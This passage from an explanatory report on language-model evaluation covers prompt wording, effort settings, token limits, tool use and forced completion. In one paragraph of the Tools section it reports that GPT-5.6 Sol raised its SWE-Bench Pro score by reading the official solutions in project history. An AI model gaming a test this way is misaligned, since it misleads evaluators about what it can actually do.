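| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 16.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1% | 22.6% | 22.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 33.7% | 5.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5% | 34.8% | 31.2% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 19.2% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

Most of the very low scores reflect missing answers rather than bad mathematics. With the first prompt, 99.5% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses contained no boxed answer. The prompt gave the answer format as `\boxed{ANSWER}`, and in 43.8% of its responses, Qwen3-8B copied the word "ANSWER" into the box instead of giving a number. Adding one worked example, "What is 1+1?" with the answer 2 in a box, almost eliminated the copying. Llama-3.2-3B already had few formatting failures, and the example did not help it.

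No single correction would make these prompts equivalent, because each one affects the models differently. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B score within a point of each other with the first prompt and about 30 points apart with the third. With the third prompt, 91% of Qwen3-8B's responses contained no boxed answer, so an evaluator who used only that prompt might mistakenly conclude that Qwen2.5-7B was far better at mathematics.

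Worked examples can also lower scores. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples before each of 1,000 MMLU questions and changed only their order. The five orders produced scores of 35.8%, 48.0%, 51.0%, 68.9% and 69.8%, and the examples' original order produced the lowest. A 34-point spread across 1,000 questions is too large to be chance, but five orders of one set of examples are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

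A score of 35.8% on MMLU is suspiciously low for Qwen3-8B. In Verma's tests, the larger Qwen3-14B scored 75.2% with five examples and 77.2% with none. Some orders of the examples may have led Qwen3-8B to write answers that the scoring program could not read, but we can't tell from the scores alone. Reasoning models seldom need examples, so leaving them out is an easy way to avoid this risk. None of the four GPQA Diamond templates that Epoch AI compared includes examples.

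### The cost of a strict answer format

A strict format makes the answer easier to find, but it can also lead the model to answer before it has worked through the question. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) measured both effects on eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The study used MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 5,700 MMLU questions, and extracted answers both with search patterns and with a language model trained for the task.

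| Prompt | Accuracy, search patterns | Accuracy, language model | Responses with no pattern match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 57.8% | 59.7% | 5.5% |
| Reason first, then answer | 57.6% | 60.3% | 8.2% |
| Answer in a fixed format | 57.7% | 58.0% | 0.6% |

When search patterns extracted the answers, the three prompts appeared equally good. The language model recovered more answers from the free-form responses, and with it the "reason first" prompt scored 2.3 points higher than the fixed format. The search patterns had missed enough answers to hide the benefit of reasoning. The gain was 3.6 points on science and mathematics questions (47.2% against 43.6%), but there was none on humanities questions, where recalling a fact is often enough.

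The language model's figures are less certain for free-form responses than for the fixed format. Molfese and colleagues compared its answers with those of human readers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the two scored 98.4 with the fixed format and 89.7 when the models reasoned first.

An evaluator can go further and force the format. In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break a set of rules, such as the syntax of JSON, a standard format for structured data. Verma compared free-form answers, a request for JSON and forced JSON on 200 GSM8K questions, with thinking mode off and five runs each:

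| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Requesting JSON raised two of the scores and lowered the third by 3.4 points. Forcing JSON lowered all three scores compared with only requesting it, by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The rules enforcing the format may have limited how much the models could work through the problem before answering, but Verma did not test this.

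These drawbacks are probably smaller for a reasoning model that works through the question before formatting its answer. An instruction about the last line, like the one in simple-evals, then applies only after the reasoning is finished. Instructions that govern the whole response, such as "output only the answer", are best avoided unless the evaluator wants to measure how well a model answers without visible reasoning.

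### How much wording matters for current models

Epoch AI thinks the prompt usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks like GPQA Diamond, though it mattered more for earlier models. The small effect of moving the instruction in Sun and colleagues' tests supports this, as does the close agreement, noted earlier, between three evaluators' scores for GPT-6 Astra. Those scores are so high that a better prompt could add little, but a bad one could still lower them a lot, so all three evaluators' prompts probably work well for that model.

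Most of the evidence that prompt wording and question format have large effects comes from models that were not reasoning at length. Westerhoff and colleagues' models had only 50 tokens and no thinking mode, and Molfese and colleagues tested small models that were not trained for long reasoning. Most of the large losses came from answers that were missing or in the wrong place. A model that reasons at length can still fail this way, but a sensible request for the final answer, with enough room to give it, makes such failures less likely.

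Benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond may be more sensitive to prompt wording. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, an ICML 2026 paper, reproduces MMLU and three science benchmarks and reports that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The effects went in opposite directions on different types of task, so a prompt that raises scores on one benchmark could lower them on another. Access to tools mattered much more than wording. Without tools, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on MatSciBench, a materials science benchmark, fell from 74% to 38%.

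Epoch AI makes a similar exception for agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, changing the software that runs the agent moved scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. That software supplies the tools as well as the prompts, so wording accounts for only part of the difference.

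The order of the options is the main exception on GPQA Diamond. Sun and colleagues' larger models were reasoning models that could reason before answering, and their scores still changed by an average of 4 points when the correct answer moved to a different position. The effect should shrink as models improve, because a preference for one letter matters only when the model is unsure. For example, a model might solve 92% of the questions and guess on the rest, choosing A for 40% of its guesses. Making A the correct answer to every question would then raise its score by only 1.2 points compared with shuffling the options. Open-answer tests such as HLE-Diamond avoid the problem because they have no options to order.

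## Reasoning effort and token limits

Besides writing the prompt, an evaluator decides how much the model may write in reply. Reports often call this the "budget", a word that can mean any of three quantities:

- The effort requested influences how long the model reasons but doesn't fix a length.
- The token limit is a hard maximum that ends a response whether or not it contains an answer.
- The tokens used are the length of the response itself, which the evaluator can only measure afterward. It depends on the effort, the limit, the question and chance.

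### How each one acts on a response

Developers build effort settings in different ways, so "high" has no common meaning across models. For its gpt-oss models, OpenAI puts a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system message and trains the models to reason for longer when the phrase names a higher level. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe several other methods in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a set length. Kimi K3 was penalized in training for exceeding a token budget on each problem, while Inkling was penalized for every token, at a rate that depended on the requested effort.

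A token limit has no effect until a response reaches it. When Verma raised the limit for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K from 1,024 tokens to 4,096, the average response grew only from 290 tokens to 293. Effort, by contrast, changes the whole response. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) cites DeepSeek's figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose average answer on AIME 2026 grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400 when the effort setting went from 25 to 100. An 8,000-token limit would fit a typical response at the lower setting but cut off a typical one at the higher setting.

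On commercial models, the token limit usually covers text the evaluator never sees. According to OpenAI's documentation, its limit counts hidden reasoning, the visible answer and formatting tokens together. A response that reaches the limit is marked "incomplete" and may contain no visible text. OpenAI recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first testing a model.

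Token use is a poor guide to ability across different models. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues found in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other on AIME 2025, although DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens. On the hardest part of *ThermoQA* (2026), a thermodynamics benchmark, Claude Opus used roughly 20 times as many tokens as Gemini to score about 6 points higher.

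### Accuracy at different effort levels

For a single model, more effort usually raises the score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for both models at three levels, without tools:

| Benchmark | Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss-120b | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
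| GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss-20b | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to high adds 55 points to the smaller model's AIME score but only 15 to its GPQA Diamond score. High effort can also hide a difference between models. On AIME, the larger model's lead shrinks from 13 points at low effort to less than one point at high effort.

OpenAI also plots these scores against average response length, on axes marked from 2,000 tokens to 16,000 for AIME 2025 and to 32,000 for GPQA Diamond. It describes the returns as roughly log-linear. Each doubling of length therefore adds about the same number of points, so each further point takes more additional tokens than the last.

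Sun, Kwon and colleagues measured similar curves for eight newer models. They made ten attempts at each AIME 2026 problem and four at each GPQA Diamond question, with a limit of 128,000 tokens. The last column of this table shows the highest effort level they tested, which was "xhigh" for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and "max" for Kimi K3.

| Benchmark | Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
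|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| AIME 2026 | Kimi K3 | – | 65.7% | – | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
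| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Kimi K3 | – | 84.2% | – | 91.5% | 94.3% |

Most of the gain comes from turning reasoning on. After that, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has little left to gain on these tests. Raising reasoning effort from low to the highest level improved its score by 3 points on AIME and 2 on GPQA Diamond, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna improved by 21 and 8.

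Harder tests leave more room for scores to rise with reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra, since replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra, at five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of science, coding, knowledge and office work. The model scored 43 at low, 52 at medium, 55 at both high and xhigh, and 57 at max. Going from low to medium used 1.8 times as many tokens and added 9 points, while going from high to max used 2.1 times as many and added 2, so the returns shrank faster than a log-linear curve would predict.

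Scores don't always rise with reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5 did better on both benchmarks with reasoning turned off than at low effort. The 7-point difference on AIME is about twice the largest standard error that generation noise could produce, so it is probably real for these problems. With reasoning turned off, the model may have worked through the problems in its visible answers, and it may have done less reasoning in total at low effort.

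*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, shows a larger reversal. Gemini 3.8 Flash's first answers were fully correct on 14.0% of 200 questions at low effort, 20.5% at medium and 6.0% at high. Its reasoning grew by only 9% between medium and high, from about 5,280 tokens to 5,770, so length alone can't explain the fall. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose with effort, from 59.5% at low to 67.0% at medium and 73.0% at high.

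A model's average score can also rise with effort while it stops solving some questions. Sun, Kwon and colleagues counted a GPQA Diamond question as solved if any of four attempts was correct. Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four medium attempts on five questions that it had solved at low. They caution that chance can produce such reversals. A model with a 30% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail four times in a row 24% of the time, even if effort makes no difference.

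### Comparing models at different settings

Effort settings can change which model scores higher. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Kimi K3 by 7 points on GPQA Diamond. At the highest levels tested, Kimi K3 led by 1 point, which is too small a gap to mean much. Sun, Kwon and colleagues also left out the "max" setting for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because of cost, so the comparison isn't equal.

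*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. It warns that ranking each model at its own highest effort level mixes differences in ability with differences in effort, and recommends comparing models only at levels with the same name. That helps within one developer's range, but levels with the same name may differ greatly between developers. With effort set to "none", GPT-5.6 Terra scored 7.3% on AIME 2026 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7%. Comparing scores at similar token use, or plotting each model's scores against token use, avoids relying on the names.

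Leaving the effort setting out of a request can also make a comparison uneven, because defaults differ between companies. Moon (2026) checked the defaults of several models in *The Price of Thinking*. The GPT-5.6 models use medium, while the documented default for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 is high.

Moon also ran Claude Sonnet 5 on AIME 2026 with effort set to high and with the setting omitted, which should have the same effect. With five attempts per problem, the model scored 92.7% and 91.3% respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

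### What a token limit does to a score

Verma measured the effect of a token limit most clearly, running Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions at seven limits and changing nothing else. The truncation rate is the share of responses cut off by the limit.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
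| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The same model scores very poorly on grade-school mathematics at the lowest token limit in the table and very well at the highest. Its score rises most steeply between limits of 128 and 512 tokens, because most of its responses naturally end within that range.

A simple formula explains the shape. If t is the truncation rate, then:

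score = (1 − t) × accuracy of completed responses + t × accuracy of truncated responses

Raising the limit lowers t. Once the limit is longer than almost every response the model would write, t is close to zero and the score plateaus. In a second sweep, Verma got 93.25% at both 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and 93.18% at 4,096. Only seven of the 1,319 final answers differed between the 1,024 and 4,096 limits.

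The formula also shows that some truncated responses are marked correct. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished, but 51.55% of all responses were marked correct. At least 18% of the truncated responses must therefore have been marked correct, even if every completed one was right. Some had probably stated the answer already and were cut off in a closing remark. In others, the extractor may have picked up the right number from unfinished work. An evaluator can also make the model answer after it reaches the token limit, which adds a step to the procedure.

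Verma recommends raising the token limit on a sample of questions until truncation is near zero and the score stops improving, then confirming the choice on a separate sample. Average response length is not enough to choose a limit. The average response in the second sweep was about 290 tokens, yet a 512-token limit in the first sweep still cut off 3% of responses. The truncation rate is more useful because it limits how many points truncation could have lost. If 0.2% of responses are truncated, raising the limit can add at most 0.2 points.

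Evaluators can often use a single run with a high token limit to measure how scores change at lower limits. A limit normally doesn't affect what the model writes before reaching it, so cutting the stored outputs at 256 or 512 tokens and rescoring them gives nearly the same result as running the model with those limits.

### Harder problems and longer reasoning

Verma's numbers don't apply to reasoning models on difficult tests. Qwen3-8B is small, GSM8K is easy, and the average of 290 tokens suggests that the model ran with thinking off. When Verma turned thinking on and kept the 256-token limit, accuracy was 8.4%. The limit truncated every response, and on average the reasoning used all 256 tokens, leaving none for the answer.

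Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the token limit for three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. Lower limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems that needed long solutions. They also surveyed reasoning models whose original papers used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens on AIME 2024, so some published scores may reflect much tighter limits than others.

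Even a 32,000-token limit can be too low. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than that to be evaluated properly on GPQA Diamond. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished answering, but they often hit the token limit first on CogniLoad, a reasoning benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% on it, about the same as o4-mini at 76%, while using more than twice as many tokens. With a higher limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro might have outscored o4-mini.

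A token limit may also have lowered the score of a 2026 model. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.7% on AIME 2026 in Sun, Kwon and colleagues' tests, which allowed 128,000 tokens. It averaged 92.0% in Moon's two runs, which allowed 64,000. Generation noise would seldom produce a gap that large, and in early trials Moon had seen the model reach the limit without answering on one AIME problem. However, the two studies also used different prompts and extractors, so the limit may not be the cause.

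For the newest models, the provider's maximum may be high enough to avoid truncation on most questions. OpenAI allows GPT-6 Astra up to 128,000 output tokens, and Artificial Analysis measured an average of about 27,000 per task at max effort. A few responses can be much longer than the average, so the truncation rate is still worth checking.

Raising the token limit doesn't make every truncated response correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that responses close to 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, as expected when responses are cut off. But among responses that finished normally, longer ones were also wrong more often. Verma's sweep shows a mild version of this pattern. Raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens let about 37 more responses finish but added only 15 correct answers.

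This is consistent with the finding that more effort raises scores, because a model tends to write more on questions it finds hard. Its long responses are therefore often wrong even if the extra reasoning helped. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use tasks, found both patterns across ten models. Models that used more reasoning tokens tended to score lower, but raising the effort for each model separately improved five models' scores, left four unchanged and lowered one.

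Gemini 3.5 Flash was the model that got worse, falling from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high effort. The benchmark allows 20 steps per task, and the model reached that limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. A token limit can have the same effect on a mathematics test. Suppose a model finishes 98% of its responses at low effort and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 78.4%. At high effort, it gets 92% of its completed responses right but finishes only 75% of them, so its score falls to 69% even though its reasoning has improved. A limit chosen at one effort level therefore needs to be rechecked at every higher level.

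### Limits and settings that evaluators don't see

An evaluator can choose a sensible limit and effort level and still not get them. Many people use open-weight models through providers, companies that run the models on their own servers. Epoch AI tested five such models on GPQA Diamond through a range of providers, averaging four runs each, and found differences in scores for all five. Several of the faults affected how much the model could write:

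- Some providers returned empty or cut-off responses before the limit was reached.
- SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, even when the request asked for more.
- Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to providers. As a result, gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high.
- A few responses ran past the default time limit of ten minutes, and on rare occasions a model repeated the same text until it ran out of tokens.

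Providers may have since fixed some of these faults, but Epoch AI found that they most affected newly released models, which evaluators are in the greatest hurry to test.

Software between the evaluator and the model can also change the effort setting by design. Vercel's gateway, which sends requests to many companies' models, translates effort levels to suit each model, so "max" can become "xhigh". Settings can also interfere with each other. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, describes a fault in one of the company's interfaces that made GPT-5.4 reason even when reasoning was turned off, if the request included a token limit. The model used the whole limit on reasoning and returned an empty answer.

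Stored outputs make most of these problems easy to find. Moon sorts every response into one of five outcomes: correct, wrong, no answer because of the token limit, no answer for another reason, and provider failure. If many responses stop at the same token count below the requested limit, the provider is probably imposing a lower limit.

Scores that barely change with reasoning effort are another warning sign. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), gpt-oss averaged 68.9% on AIME 2025 at medium effort and 69.0% at high effort, whereas OpenAI reported gains of 12 to 20 points between those levels and scores above 91% at high effort. A token limit that cut off the longer responses could produce this pattern, but so could other settings.

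### Repeated attempts and voting

A model can also use more computation by trying a question several times. What this does to the score depends on how the evaluator combines the attempts. Here is an invented example with five AIME-style questions and five attempts at each:

| Correct answer | The model's five answers | Share correct | Majority vote | Any correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | 204, 204, 204, 204, 204 | 100% | Right | Yes |
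| 25 | 25, 25, 25, 31, 40 | 60% | Right | Yes |
| 117 | 117, 117, 45, 72, 90 | 40% | Right | Yes |
| 60 | 60, 12, 12, 12, 48 | 20% | Wrong | Yes |
| 8 | 3, 3, 5, 16, 20 | 0% | Wrong | No |
| Score | | 44% (pass@1) | 60% | 80% (pass@5) |

The responses are the same in all three columns. Majority voting scores only the model's most common answer. This raised the score on the third question, where the correct answer won with two votes because the wrong answers were all different, and lowered it on the fourth, where the model kept making the same mistake. Pass@5 can't be lower than the other two, because one correct attempt is enough.

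A user could apply majority voting without knowing the answer. Pass@5 gives credit for a correct attempt that the user might be unable to identify, so it describes what a system could achieve with a perfect checker. Some reports use "mean@k" for an average over k attempts, which estimates pass@1, not pass@k.

On multiple-choice tests, pass@k rewards guessing. With four options, five independent random guesses include the right one 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of the time. Balachandran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond rose from an average of 48.1% to 74.2% when they counted the best of five attempts, which is slightly worse than random guessing would do. They take the 74.2%, only 3.5 points below the best average score of any reasoning model they tested, as a sign of what GPT-4o could achieve if it learned to choose its best answer, but it is little evidence of how much science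 the model knows. Pass@k is much better suited to AIME, which has a thousand possible answers.

OpenAI offers a "pro" mode on its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models that does more model work for each answer and is separate from the effort setting. Two evaluators could therefore both report "high" effort even if one used pro mode and many more tokens.

### Tools

Tools can replace reasoning, because a model that can run code doesn't have to do long calculations in text. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 91.6% at medium effort with tools, almost the same as its 92.5% at high effort without them. Tools added about 20 points for both gpt-oss models at low effort and 5 to 7 points at high effort, where scores were already higher and had less room to improve. On GPQA Diamond, tools never added more than 3 points.

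How the harness manages a long task can affect the score even more than effort does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on an interactive reasoning benchmark. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max. With the other, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests, it scored at least 98% at every effort level from low to max.

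Higher effort may also give a model with tools more chances to find the answer instead of working it out. Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the model could find the official solution in each project's stored history. The model read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both effort levels.

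## Forcing an answer from unfinished reasoning

When a response reaches the token limit, the evaluator often has thousands of tokens of reasoning but no answer, and the question normally scores zero. Some evaluators instead make the model answer from whatever reasoning it has produced. This forced completion can recover correct answers that the limit would have cut off. It can also lower a score considerably if the evaluator stops the model too soon.

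### How forced completion works

A language model continues whatever text it receives, including text it didn't write. An evaluator can therefore add a few words to the end of unfinished reasoning, and the model will carry on as if it had written them. The procedure has three steps:

1. The evaluator lets the model reason up to a chosen number of tokens. If the model finishes before then, its own answer stands.
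2. The evaluator adds closing text and the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, used a sentence for Qwen3-14B that begins "Considering the limited time by the user, I have to give the solution". The gpt-oss models write their reasoning and their answers in separate channels, so for them the evaluator closes one channel and opens the other.
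3. The evaluator either lets the model write a short answer or compares the probabilities of the options at the point where the answer would start.

In the physics question about two quantum states, for example, a model stopped halfway might assign a probability of 54% to the letter C, 18% to A, and 9% each to B and D, with the remaining 10% on other text. The forced answer is C, which has 60% of the four letters' total probability. A model's vocabulary can contain more than one version of a letter, such as "C" with and without a space before it, so Carlon and colleagues added the probabilities of these versions together.

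Comparing the probabilities of the answer options always produces an answer, but it works only when the evaluator can list those options. For a mathematics problem, the model has to write its answer, and it may not do so clearly. Even on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, when Carlon and colleagues stopped Qwen3-14B at 512 tokens and let it write up to 16 more, about 3% of responses had no readable answer letter.

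The idea goes back at least to budget forcing, from the 2025 paper *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several methods of controlling how much a model reasons, mostly to save money and time. Benchmark testers also use it to handle responses that hit the limit.

Forced completion requires access to the model's reasoning and a way to add text to it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has both. If a developer hides the reasoning, the evaluator can't force an answer and has to either accept the missing answer or rerun the question with a higher limit.

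### Three ways to count unfinished runs

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions. It finishes 70 of them and gets 60 right. The evaluator then forces answers to the other 30, and 12 of these are correct. The evaluator could report any of three scores:

| Treatment of the 30 unfinished runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Force an answer | (60 + 12) / 100 | 72% |
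| Drop them | 60 / 70 | 85.7% |

Dropping the unfinished runs gives the highest score because of a selection effect. Models tend to reason for longer on questions they find hard, so the 30 dropped questions are mostly hard ones. The 85.7% covers only the questions this model finished within the limit, and another model would finish a different set. Suppose a second model finishes 95 questions and gets 76 right. It leads by 16 points when unfinished runs count as wrong, but trails by almost 6 (80% against 85.7%) when the evaluator drops them.

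The forced score can include lucky guesses. If each question has four options, a model could get 12 of the 30 right by solving six and guessing on the other 24, because a quarter of its guesses would be correct on average. On AIME, guessing almost never works, so nearly all 12 correct answers would have to come from the model's reasoning.

Real results show the same pattern. Carlon and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions with up to 28,000 tokens of reasoning, then forced answers from earlier points in the same responses. Their figures imply these scores:

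| Tokens of reasoning | Unfinished runs | Counted as wrong | Forced | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | 0% | 37.4% | – |
| 512 | 196 | 1.0% | 42.4% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 152 | 19.7% | 53.5% | 84.8% |
| 8,192 | 37 | 53.5% | 59.1% | 65.8% |
| 16,384 | 0 | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |

With enough tokens to finish every question, the model scored 62.6%. At a limit of 2,048 tokens, forcing an answer put the score 9 points below this, counting unfinished runs as wrong put it 43 points below, and dropping them put it 22 points above. At 8,192 tokens, forcing an answer put the score 3.5 points below and dropping unfinished runs put it 3.2 points above.

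The 37 questions still unfinished at 8,192 tokens explain the direction of these errors. When allowed to continue, the model got 18 of them (49%) right, compared with 66% of the questions it had already finished. The unfinished questions were harder, so dropping them raised the score. When forced to answer the 37 without further reasoning, the model got only 11 right, seven fewer than when it could continue.

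Counting unfinished runs as wrong makes sense when finishing is part of the task. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, gave a small model 64 multiplication problems in a single prompt and marked as wrong any problem it hadn't answered within 49,152 tokens. They wanted to know how long the model could keep making progress, so they needed to count missing answers as failures.

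Accuracy on finished runs alone can help explain why a score has fallen. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, which reduces the computation a model needs by setting some of its weights to zero. They took difficult MATH-500 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had solved and gave them to a version with 60% of the weights removed. The pruned model solved only 77.8% of them, but it was right on 93.5% of those it finished. It failed to finish 16.8% and answered 5.4% incorrectly, so most of the drop came from unfinished runs.

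### Checking the forced answers

A forced answer is useful only if it reflects the reasoning that came before it. Carlon and colleagues first tested this on finished reasoning. They removed the final answer and forced a new one by comparing the options' probabilities. The new answer matched the original in 98.3% to 100% of cases for Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, so the method reliably recovers a conclusion the model has already reached. Unfinished reasoning needed other tests because it has no final answer to compare with.

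In one of these, the researchers replaced the unfinished reasoning with other text of the same length. The table shows average accuracy across several stopping points on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

| Text before the forced answer | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | 52% | 39% |
| The same tokens in random order | 43% | 33% |
| Random tokens | 39% | 31% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 34% | 21% |

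The models did best with their own reasoning, so the forced answers depended on the content of that reasoning. They did worse with reasoning about a different question than with random tokens, perhaps because it pointed them toward an unrelated answer.

Carlon and colleagues also wrote 96 artificial questions that gave no clue to their answers, and scripted reasoning for them that stated the answer either immediately or somewhat later. Answers forced at 64 tokens were 100% correct when the script stated the answer immediately and 25% correct, the same as guessing, when it stated the answer later. By 512 tokens, both scripts had stated the answer, and the forced answers were 100% correct for both. This confirms that the method can detect an answer when one is present, although real reasoning is seldom so explicit.

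The method of forcing an answer mattered little in the main comparisons. For the gpt-oss models, the differences between effort levels were almost the same whether the models wrote their answers or probabilities were compared. For Qwen3-14B, three versions of the closing text changed the estimated effect of one prompt by less than a point. That test could miss a closing text that raised or lowered every score by the same amount.

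### Low effort against high effort cut short

Shorter reasoning sometimes gives good results under a tight token limit. The model might reach a better answer from the same number of tokens, or it might stop sooner and have its answer ready. Researchers usually plot final accuracy against response length, which can't separate these explanations, so Carlon and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question after the same amount of reasoning.

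For the gpt-oss models, they let a low-effort run finish and measured its reasoning. They then cut a high-effort run on the same question at that length and forced an answer from both. If the low-effort run stopped after 300 tokens, for example, they used only the first 300 tokens of the high-effort run. They repeated this with medium effort, using three runs per question on all of GPQA Diamond and on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. The table shows how many points the completed lower-effort reasoning led by:

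| Model | Benchmark | Low effort's lead over cut high effort | Medium effort's lead over cut high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | GPQA Diamond | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MMLU-Pro | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA Diamond | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU-Pro | 26.3 | 24.2 |

All eight leads are statistically significant, but the design favors lower effort because it compares the runs at the moment the lower-effort run was ready to answer. When the researchers stopped every run at 512 tokens instead, lower effort led by 2.8 to 19.0 points.

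The fixed stopping point also showed that lower effort did better mainly because it had already finished. The largest lead, 19.0 points, was for gpt-oss-120b at low effort on GPQA Diamond. In 74% of those pairs, the low-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. These pairs accounted for 15.8 of the 19.0 points, and pairs in which neither run had finished accounted for the other 3.2. Across all eight comparisons, pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points. The differences within them were never statistically significant, so the unfinished reasoning at lower effort was not clearly better.

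High effort can score better than low effort when the model has enough tokens to finish reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 13 points higher on GPQA Diamond at high effort than at low. An evaluator who forced every answer at 512 tokens would conclude that low effort works better.

The models' certainty also differed. After completed lower-effort reasoning, they gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of cases, compared with 0.2% to 12% after high-effort reasoning cut at the same length. A model that has finished with a wrong answer tends to be nearly certain of it, while one stopped midway usually gives the alternatives some probability. Accuracy doesn't measure this difference. Log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, was better for the cut high-effort reasoning in all eight comparisons.

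### Asking for a quick answer

An evaluator can also request shorter reasoning in the prompt. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B how many tokens it had and asked it to use a suitable strategy, its reasoning became 12% to 17% shorter. The size of the stated limit had little effect on length. On GPQA Diamond, the median was about 3,740 tokens when the prompt allowed 512 and 3,925 when it allowed 16,384. Only 1.9% of runs given the 512-token limit stayed within it.

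This prompt had little effect on accuracy at a fixed stopping point. Across four stopping points on each benchmark, the change ranged from −0.9 to +2.0 points. Only the largest gain, on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens, was statistically significant.

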